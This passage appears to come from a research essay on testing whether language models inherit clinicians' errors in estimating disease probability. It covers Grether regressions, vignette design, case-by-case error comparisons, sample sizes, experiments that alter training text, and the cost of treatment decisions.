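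When two models were both wrong, they named the same wrong diagnosis more often than a physician and a model did. This is some evidence that models don't mostly copy physicians' mistakes, at least for diagnoses. But physicians differ from one another, so a model that had learned the profession's typical errors would not match any one physician closely. The models in this study are also several generations old, and none of the participants gave probabilities, so the study could have missed a shared tendency to overestimate.

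### Accepting good advice and rejecting bad

A model that gives better estimates than clinicians does not correct them unless they use its estimates well. Suppose a clinician working alone is right about 60 of 100 patients and a model is right about 80. They are both right about 50, so the model could correct the clinician on 30 patients and mislead the clinician on 10. With advice, the clinician's total is

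60 + good corrections accepted − bad advice accepted

| How the clinician uses the advice | Good corrections accepted | Bad advice accepted | Patients judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0 of 30 | 0 of 10 | 60 |
| Accepts half of each | 15 | 5 | 70 |
| Accepts everything | 30 | 10 | 80 |
| Is fairly discerning | 27 | 3 | 84 |

A clinician has to be quite discerning to do better than the model alone. Accepting 20 of the 30 good corrections would not be enough, even if the clinician rejected all the bad advice. Agarwal and colleagues similarly conclude that unless radiologists' mistakes in using AI predictions can be corrected, it is usually better to assign each case to either a radiologist or the AI than to a radiologist with AI assistance.

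Clinicians need some sign of when a model is likely to be wrong, and its stated confidence may not provide one. In Ay and colleagues' study, GPT-5.5 was almost equally confident whether its prediction was right or wrong. Disagreement between two estimates is a more promising sign, provided they are independent. Lopez and colleagues recommend asking easily swayed models for their diagnoses before sharing the clinician's own. Clinicians can keep the model from influencing their own estimate by writing down a probability before reading its answer. Comparing the two figures can then show which patients need a second look. When both contain the same error, as on the pneumonia vignette, the figures will agree and the comparison won't reveal it.

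## How to test for inherited errors

Several of the studies above found clinicians and models making similar errors, but none could show where the models' errors came from. A better evaluation would measure a model's error precisely, check whether it rises and falls with clinicians' error from case to case, and then change the training text to see whether the model's error changes. Measuring the error is the easiest part, because researchers can use questions that supply all the numbers.

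### Varying the base rate and the strength of the test

A single puzzle can show that a model is wrong, but not why. Researchers can learn more by asking many versions of the puzzle, changing the base rate and the likelihood ratio independently, and fitting an equation to the answers:

**log posttest odds = a × log pretest odds + b × log likelihood ratio + c**

Economists call this a Grether regression, after David Grether, who published it in 1980. A person or model that follows Bayes' rule has a = 1, b = 1 and c = 0. If a is below 1, the person or model neglects the base rate. If b is below 1, they give the test result too little weight. If c is positive, their odds are too high by the same factor on every question.

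Suppose a test has a likelihood ratio of 20, and researchers ask a model about it at two base rates:

| Base rate | Correct answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 30% |
| 1 in 10 | 69% | 75% |

The pretest odds, 1 to 999 and 1 to 9, differ by a factor of 111, so the correct posttest odds also differ by a factor of 111. The model's answers amount to odds of 0.43 and 3, which differ by a factor of only 7. Therefore

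a = log 7 ÷ log 111 = 0.41

A researcher who tested only the base rate of 1 in 10 would have seen an answer six percentage points too high and missed most of the problem.

Two questions about the same test cannot separate b from c, because the model may give the result too little weight (b = 0.67, c = 0) or weigh it correctly and then lower all its odds (b = 1, c = −0.99). Asking about a weaker test, with a likelihood ratio of 3, would help distinguish the two. At a base rate of 1 in 10, the correct answer is 25%, but a model that underweights results would give 46% and a model that lowers all its odds would give 31%. Real answers are noisy, so a researcher might combine four base rates with four likelihood ratios, including some below 1 for negative results, and write several stories for each of the 16 combinations.

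The test problems should cover a wide range of base rates. *On the generality and cognitive basis of base-rate neglect* (Stengard, Juslin and colleagues, 2022) points out that almost all the evidence for base-rate neglect comes from problems with extreme numbers. A model might handle a prevalence of 1 in 1,000 well because its training data included many versions of the famous puzzles, and still handle 1 in 8 badly.

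Changing sensitivity and specificity separately would also show which mistake produced a low value of a. Suppose the sensitivity stays at 80% while the specificity rises from 90% to 99%. Someone who ignores the base rate and starts from even odds will raise their answer from 89% to 99%, while someone who mistakes the sensitivity for the posttest probability will answer 80% both times.

### Human weights vary from task to task

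Researchers cannot take clinicians' values of a and b from earlier experiments on other people, because the values depend heavily on the task. *Belief Bias Identification* (2024) estimated that participants gave their earlier beliefs a weight of 0.68 and new evidence a weight of 2.20, so they overreacted to evidence. *CogBench* (2024) describes a task with a wheel of fortune and two urns of coloured balls, in which people gave both the base rate and the evidence a weight below 1. To compare clinicians with a model, researchers have to ask both the same questions.

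They should also fit the equation to each clinician separately. An average a of 0.45 could mean that everyone gives the base rate about half its proper weight, or that roughly half the group ignores it and the rest use it correctly. *The Surprising Benefits of Base Rate Neglect in Robust Aggregation* (2024) reports an experiment in which participants' average was 0.45. Of their predictions, 5% ignored the base rate completely, 12% matched Bayes' rule, and the rest did neither. A model that always gave the base rate 45% of its proper weight would match that group's average but still behave differently from some of its members.

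*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) proposes a different measure, the correlation between the changes a model makes to its log odds and the changes its own likelihood ratios imply. This correlation is useful for checking coherence but ignores scale. A model that doubled every change would have a correlation of 1, even though it would treat a likelihood ratio of 20 as 400. The regression would show this error, because b would be 2.

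### When clinicians supply the starting estimate

When a vignette gives no numbers, researchers can put either the reference pretest probability or the clinician's own estimate of it into the equation. Both versions are worth calculating. Using the reference probability measures the whole error, so c includes any constant inflation of the odds, which fear of missing a disease might cause. Using the clinician's estimate cancels out that inflation and measures only the revision.

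A clinician's own estimate is also a noisy record of what the clinician believes. Someone who thinks a disease is about 7% likely may write 5% or 10%, then revise from the 7%. This noise pushes a towards zero:

measured a = true a × variance of beliefs ÷ (variance of beliefs + variance of noise)

If the variance of real beliefs is four times that of the noise, a clinician who follows Bayes' rule will appear to have an a of 0.8. *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024) deals with this by predicting each participant's reported belief from the true base rate, which the experimenters had set, and using the prediction in the regression. Researchers could do the same with vignettes that state a base rate.

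Answers of 0% and 100% are also hard to analyze, because their log odds are infinite. *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* drops answers with undefined log odds, which removes the most extreme ones. Morgan and colleagues changed 0% to 0.1% and 100% to 99.9%. The replacement value strongly affects the implied likelihood ratio. For a clinician who moves from 1% to 100%, the ratio is about 99,000 if 100% becomes 99.9%, and about 9,800 if it becomes 99%. This hardly affects the medians that Morgan and colleagues report, but it can affect a regression, which uses every value. Asking for answers such as "1 in 5,000" would avoid some of these cases, and repeating the analysis with other replacement values would show whether the rest affect the conclusion.

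### Fitting the equation to the existing survey

The published medians are enough for a rough trial of the method. These figures come from fitting the equation to answers after positive and negative tests on Morgan and colleagues' four vignettes, using the middle of each reference range:

| | a | b | Factor by which c raises the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practitioners | 0.57 | 0.86 | 5 |
| GPT-4 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 6 |
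| o1-preview | 0.96 | 1.04 | 5 |

The equation fits poorly, so the coefficients are only weak evidence that practitioners neglected the base rate, that o1-preview did not, and that all three inflated the odds about equally. For o1-preview, the equation predicts 25% after a positive mammogram and 22% after a positive urine culture, but its answers were 2.8% and 90%. Its c averages nearly correct estimates for two diseases with huge overestimates for two others. The four vignettes also supply only four base rates, so one unusual disease can change the value of a considerably.

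The equation therefore works best on questions that supply the numbers, where it measures how well someone combines them. Finding errors in what a model knows about particular diseases requires a case-by-case comparison.

### Choosing the cases

The evaluation needs new vignettes because the old ones may be in the models' training data. A model that has memorized the published answer will seem to have corrected the clinicians' error. Brodeur and colleagues checked for memorization by comparing o1-preview's accuracy on diagnostic cases published before and after its training data ended. The model named the correct diagnosis in 79.8% of the earlier cases and 73.5% of the later ones, which was not a statistically significant difference. The percentages imply that only 34 of the 143 cases were from the later period, so the data are compatible with accuracy on the earlier cases being anywhere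 from 23 points higher to 10 points lower than on the later ones.

Another experiment used six cases that had never been released publicly, which is a stronger safeguard. Researchers could also write a new version of each old vignette, with the same disease but a different patient, and see whether a model does better on the old one. After sending cases to a company's model, researchers should assume the cases are no longer secret unless the company has agreed not to keep them.

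Each vignette needs a reference range that critics would accept. Two panels could set ranges independently, before seeing any answers. Researchers could count an estimate as wrong only if it falls outside both panels' ranges. This matters most for diseases like pneumonia, for which Ataç et al. and Morgan et al. used very different figures. A conclusion that depends on which figure is right should not count as a finding about clinicians or models.

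*Cross-Care* (Chen et al.) had usable prevalence figures for only 15 of 89 diseases, because studies of more than two thirds of the diseases reported their figures too inconsistently to combine. Models probably know diseases with good statistics best, so a test limited to those diseases would make models look better than they are. Some vignettes should therefore describe real patients from a recent, unpublished group whose outcomes a hospital has recorded. The reference is then the share of similar patients who had the disease, which cannot be in any model's training data.

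The test cases should include healthy people, patients with common illnesses and patients who very probably have the disease, so that a model cannot improve its score by giving everyone a low probability.

### Cases where clinicians and the evidence disagree about direction

The most informative vignettes are those where clinicians and published epidemiology rank diseases in opposite orders. Suppose the evidence gives disease X a 10% probability and disease Y a 4% probability, but clinicians estimate 12% for X and 30% for Y. A model that simply raised every estimate would still rank X above Y. If a model ranks Y first, it shares the clinicians' ranking error, which a general tendency to overestimate can't explain.

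A researcher can also test for inherited errors by adding one finding to a vignette. Foul-smelling urine is a good candidate, because it does not indicate an infection but may still sway clinicians. Half the clinicians and half the model runs would get a version that mentions the smell, and the rest would get a version without it. The estimated probability of infection should be the same for both versions. If the smell raises the clinicians' average estimate but not the model's, the model has corrected an error, at least for this finding.

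Researchers would first have to identify these vignettes by testing a larger set on a separate group of clinicians. Choosing them after seeing the main results would produce some apparent agreement or disagreement by chance. The set also needs diseases whose probability clinicians underestimate, perhaps malaria in children returning from travel or some rare diseases, because a model that inherits clinicians' errors should underestimate them too.

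### Testing clinicians at the same time

New vignettes require new answers from clinicians. Collecting them would also address allenlimd's objection to comparing new models with doctors from older studies, since medical practice and public awareness of testing change.

Many clinicians now use chatbots, so when their estimates agree with a model's, they may have learned from the model. Researchers should record how much each clinician uses these tools and have everyone answer without them. A coordinator could stay until each clinician finishes a paper form, as one generally did in Morgan and colleagues' 2018–19 survey. The answers from that survey are still useful as a record of what clinicians thought before these chatbots existed.

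The result can depend on which clinicians take part. In Morgan and colleagues' survey, 47% of respondents who skipped required questions had practised for more than ten years, compared with 26% of those who answered everything. A new study could reduce this problem by giving each clinician fewer vignettes.

### Wordings, repeated runs and reasoning

Each vignette should come in several wordings, assigned at random to clinicians and model runs:

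- one that asks how likely a named disease is
- one that asks for 100% to be divided among several diseases
- one that defines the disease fully, for example "an infection that needs antibiotics"

Clinicians need to be tested on the same wordings as the model, because a clearer question may remove their error too. Changing the wording cannot by itself rule out inheritance, but it can show which errors persist across wordings enough to be worth tracing.

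The order of the answers can also affect the probability researchers read from a model for an option such as "A" or "B". Samanta and colleagues repeated each question with every answer in every position and averaged the results to cancel out any preference for one letter. They also found that small models could give visibly different estimates depending on whether the same coin flips were presented in one message or over many turns. A study of how models revise a diagnosis should therefore use both formats.

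Repeated runs show how much a model's answer varies by chance, which researchers need to know before they interpret a difference between two wordings. Twenty or thirty runs are usually enough to estimate the median answer, and after that, adding more vignettes is better than adding more runs.

Researchers should test each model with reasoning on and off where possible, which would help to separate errors in combining figures from errors in the figures themselves. Clinicians could also answer twice, once quickly and once after writing down the base rate and the test's accuracy.

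### Comparing errors case by case

With answers to the same vignettes, researchers can check whether clinicians and a model go wrong in the same places. Here are invented median estimates for four diseases, each with a true probability of 5%:

| Disease | Clinicians | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 28% | 17% |
| 2 | 10% | 11% | 16% |
| 3 | 20% | 19% | 15% |
| 4 | 5% | 6% | 16% |
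| Average | 16% | 16% | 16% |

On average, both models overestimate the probability of disease by as much as clinicians do. Only Model A makes its large errors on the same diseases as clinicians, as we would expect if it had inherited their errors.

For real vignettes, the signed error is the logarithm of the ratio of stated odds to reference odds. It is positive for an overestimate and negative for an underestimate. Researchers can calculate it for the clinicians' median answer and for the model's answer, then measure how the two errors correlate across vignettes.

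This correlation can be high even if the model learned nothing from clinicians. Suppose clinicians and the model both give answers that are too close to 50%, each halving the true log odds. Both will turn a true 1% into 9% and a true 90% into 75%, so their errors will match on every vignette. Vague stories and obscure diseases can also raise the correlation, because they make some vignettes harder for everyone.

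Researchers therefore have to account for how difficult each case is before they compare models' errors with clinicians'. They could use a regression to predict each group's errors from the reference probability, the length of the case description and independent ratings of its ambiguity, and then correlate the parts of the errors that these factors do not explain. They could also test laypeople on the same cases. If a model's remaining errors match laypeople's as closely as they match clinicians', the model has probably picked up a general human habit, or the questions mislead everyone.

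Nadkarni and Omar came closest to this comparison in their study of memorable details. Their statistical model allowed error rates to vary across cases and participants, and it estimated how much more the added detail affected language models than clinicians. It did not test whether language models and clinicians chose the less probable diagnosis in the same cases. Their data could be used to test this, since both groups saw the same 21 cases.

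### How many cases and clinicians

A case-by-case comparison with few vignettes can reliably detect only very strong correlations. With four vignettes, a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant. Researchers need about 29 vignettes for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5, and about 85 for a true correlation of 0.3. Errors in measuring each vignette's median raise these numbers somewhat.

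A set of 100 vignettes is too long for one person, but each clinician can answer a random ten. If 30 clinicians are to answer each vignette, the study needs

100 × 30 ÷ 10 = 300 clinicians

That is fewer than the 553 in Morgan and colleagues' survey, which took a median of 20 minutes to complete.

Thousands of model answers do not make up for a small number of vignettes. Nadkarni and Omar collected 92,000 usable answers from models, but could compare models with clinicians on only 21 vignettes. They estimated that the detail raised the rate of choosing the less probable diagnosis by 58 percentage points more in models than in clinicians (95% confidence interval 50 to 65). They calculated the interval by resampling participants and models but not vignettes, so it doesn't show how much the result might change with a different set of 21.

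Published guidelines help more with reporting a study than with designing one. Nadkarni and Omar completed the TRIPOD-LLM checklist for medical studies of language models. Rodman and colleagues followed STROBE, which is for observational studies, and Morgan and colleagues followed a guideline for surveys. Following these guidelines helps readers see what a study did, but it doesn't ensure that the study can distinguish errors a model inherited from clinicians from errors that only resemble theirs. Nadkarni and Omar also wrote down their analysis plan in advance, which is especially important here because researchers can choose among many wordings, reference ranges and ways of adjusting for difficulty.

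### Looking for the error in training text

If a model and clinicians err on the same vignettes, the next step is to check whether the error appears in the model's training text. This is possible only for models whose developers have published that text.

Counting how often two words appear near each other is too crude. "No sign of pulmonary embolism" and "died of pulmonary embolism" both link the patient to the disease. Jia and colleagues used a better method for medical abbreviations. They searched for documents that contained the right words, had GPT-4o read up to 500 of them to see which used the abbreviation in its medical sense, and scaled up the result:

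estimated number = share of the sample that is relevant × documents found

To check for inherited probability errors, researchers could search for documents that mention both a symptom and a disease. A model could then sort a sample of them by whether they describe a patient who had the disease, describe a patient in whom doctors ruled it out, or make a general statement about how common the disease is. If 30% of 500 sampled documents describe patients with the disease, the margin of error is about four percentage points. Researchers should check some of the model's sorting by hand and record who wrote each document, because text by clinicians would support different conclusions from text by health companies.

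*Cross-Care* mentions two further steps that it did not take: searching the training text for direct statements about prevalence, and asking the model for prevalence figures. Both are important for detecting inheritance, because a model can state a disease's prevalence correctly and still overestimate the probability that a patient has it.

If a model inherits errors from its training text, its error for each disease should follow the error in that text. For example, if the text strongly exaggerates the probability of disease 1 but not disease 2, the model should too. Even a close match would not prove inheritance, because an easily recognised disease might attract many case reports and also mislead models for some other reason. To rule that out, researchers have to change the training text and test whether the model's error changes with it.

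### Changing the training text

In the most direct test, researchers would train copies of a model that differ only in how certain diseases appear in their text. They could use invented diseases, so that nothing the model already knows would interfere. Each disease would have the same symptoms and the same true prevalence, stated in a few epidemiological articles. The researchers would then vary the number of case reports and the estimates that doctors in the text give:

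| | Few case reports | Many case reports |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' estimates are accurate | Version 1 | Version 2 |
| Doctors' estimates are too high | Version 3 | Version 4 |

After training, every copy answers the same vignettes. If copies trained on Version 2 give higher estimates than those trained on Version 1, the model treats the amount of writing about a disease as a sign of how common it is. If copies trained on Version 3 give higher estimates than those trained on Version 1, the model has learned doctors' mistaken judgements. Version 4 shows whether the two effects add up or strengthen each other.

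The size of the effect is easy to express. If a tenfold increase in case reports raises the model's estimate from 5% to 20%, its odds have risen 4.75-fold, and

log 4.75 ÷ log 10 = 0.68

A value of 1 would mean the odds rose in proportion to the number of reports, and 0 would mean the reports had no effect.

Earlier work suggests that invented text can teach a model about diseases. Chen, Zhou and colleagues trained one version of RaDaR, their model for diagnosing rare diseases, on artificial cases alone. It was right 39.1% of the time, compared with 37.6% for a version trained on published case reports. Accuracy rose steadily but slowly as they increased the number of artificial cases per disease from 1 to 30. Their reported rate of improvement implies that this 30-fold increase made the model about 1.3 times as accurate. If probability estimates respond as weakly, an experiment will need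 differences of a hundredfold or more in the number of reports.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues measured whether the model named the right disease, so their result doesn't show that its probability estimates would change. They also added cases for many diseases at once, whereas the experiment proposed here changes how common one disease is in the text relative to another.

The copies need to train on the same total amount of text, so researchers replace any documents they remove with neutral ones. Each copy also needs several training runs, because with only one, a chance difference could look like an effect of the text. Itzhak and colleagues repeated the later stage of training with different random starting points and found that cognitive biases varied slightly more between runs than abilities such as factual knowledge did.

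Researchers should test the copies on the vignettes both right after pretraining and after later training, because later training can reverse an error, as it did in Laubrock's experiment. Researchers outside the largest companies could afford these experiments only with fairly small models. Repeating them with models of two or three sizes would show whether the effect shrinks as models improve, but would not establish whether the same is true of the leading models.

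### Results that would count against inheritance

Researchers should decide in advance what evidence would persuade them that an error is not inherited. Otherwise they can explain almost any result by saying the model learned the error from text nobody has examined.

The strongest evidence against inheritance would come from the training experiment. Suppose neither a hundredfold change in the number of case reports nor a large change in doctors' estimates changes the model's answers, and the study is precise enough to rule out all but a trivial effect. If the model still overestimates the probability of real diseases, training text of these kinds is not the cause. An imprecise study that finds no significant effect would not justify this conclusion.

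Three other results would make inheritance less likely for the errors tested. The model's errors might be unrelated to clinicians' errors after researchers control for difficulty. The model's answers might follow the evidence on vignettes where clinicians' habits favor the opposite answer. The model might also overestimate the probability of diseases that its training text describes accurately. None of these results would rule out inheritance, because the model could still inherit an error about one disease even if it did not inherit most of its errors.

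An error that first appears after later training is harder to interpret. The later training may have created the error by rewarding confident answers, or it may have brought out one the model had already learned. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the same later training to versions of the model that were first trained on different text. If all the versions then make the same error, the later training is the more likely source.

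Showing that a model corrects clinicians' errors also requires evidence from more than one kind of question. The model's estimates should be closer to the reference than clinicians' estimates on vignettes that clinicians get wrong, and should remain closer for new patients, new wordings, and patients who are ill.

### What each error would cost a patient

An average error in log odds treats a move from 0.1% to 1% as about the same size as a move from 10% to 50%, although only the second is likely to change what a doctor does. The evaluation should therefore also count decisions. The treatment threshold determines how much worse it is to miss an ill patient than to treat a healthy one:

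cost of a missed patient ÷ cost of an unnecessary treatment = (1 − threshold) ÷ threshold

At a threshold of 25%, missing one patient is as bad as treating three people unnecessarily. Suppose that among the same patients, Model A leaves 2 ill people untreated and treats 10 healthy ones, while Model B leaves 5 untreated and treats 2 healthy ones. Counting an unnecessary treatment as 1, the total costs are:

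| Treatment threshold | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 48 | 97 |
| 25% | 16 | 17 |
| 50% | 12 | 7 |

Model A is better when the disease is dangerous and the treatment is safe, and Model B is better when the treatment is risky.

Scoring that doesn't penalize unnecessary care can reward a model for overestimating the probability of every disease. allenlimd describes a test plan from o1-preview that listed more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy, for a patient who turned out to have Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the bowel. Graders rated the plan "helpful", one step below full marks, because the scale did not let them deduct points for unnecessary tests.

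### What existing studies have done

No published study combines these features. Rodman et al. and Brodeur et al. have the best reference probabilities, Nadkarni and Omar have the best comparison with clinicians, and Chen et al. connect models with their training text. The coin task in Samanta et al. has exact answers but no medical content. Other groups have changed training text and measured the effect on facts, stereotypes or diagnostic accuracy, but not on the probability a model gives for a disease.

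| Requirement | Rodman and colleagues; Brodeur and colleagues (probability questions) | Nadkarni and Omar | Chen and colleagues, *Cross-Care* | Samanta and colleagues (coin task) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New test items | No | Yes | No patient cases | Yes |
| Reference probabilities | Yes | No, one correct diagnosis | For 15 of 89 diseases | Yes, exact |
| Clinicians on the same items | Yes, but years earlier | Yes, 21 cases | No | No |
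| Repeated runs | Yes | Yes | Not needed | Yes |
| Reasoning on and off | No | No, off only | No | No |
| Several wordings | No | Three instructions | Ten sentence patterns | Answer order and delivery |
| Both probable and improbable conditions | No | No, the memorable diagnosis is never the most probable | Not tested | Yes |
| Base rate and strength of evidence varied separately | No | No | No | No, evidence only |
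| Errors compared item by item | No | No | With training text, not clinicians | No |
| Training text examined | No | No | Yes | No |
| Training text changed | No | No | No | No |
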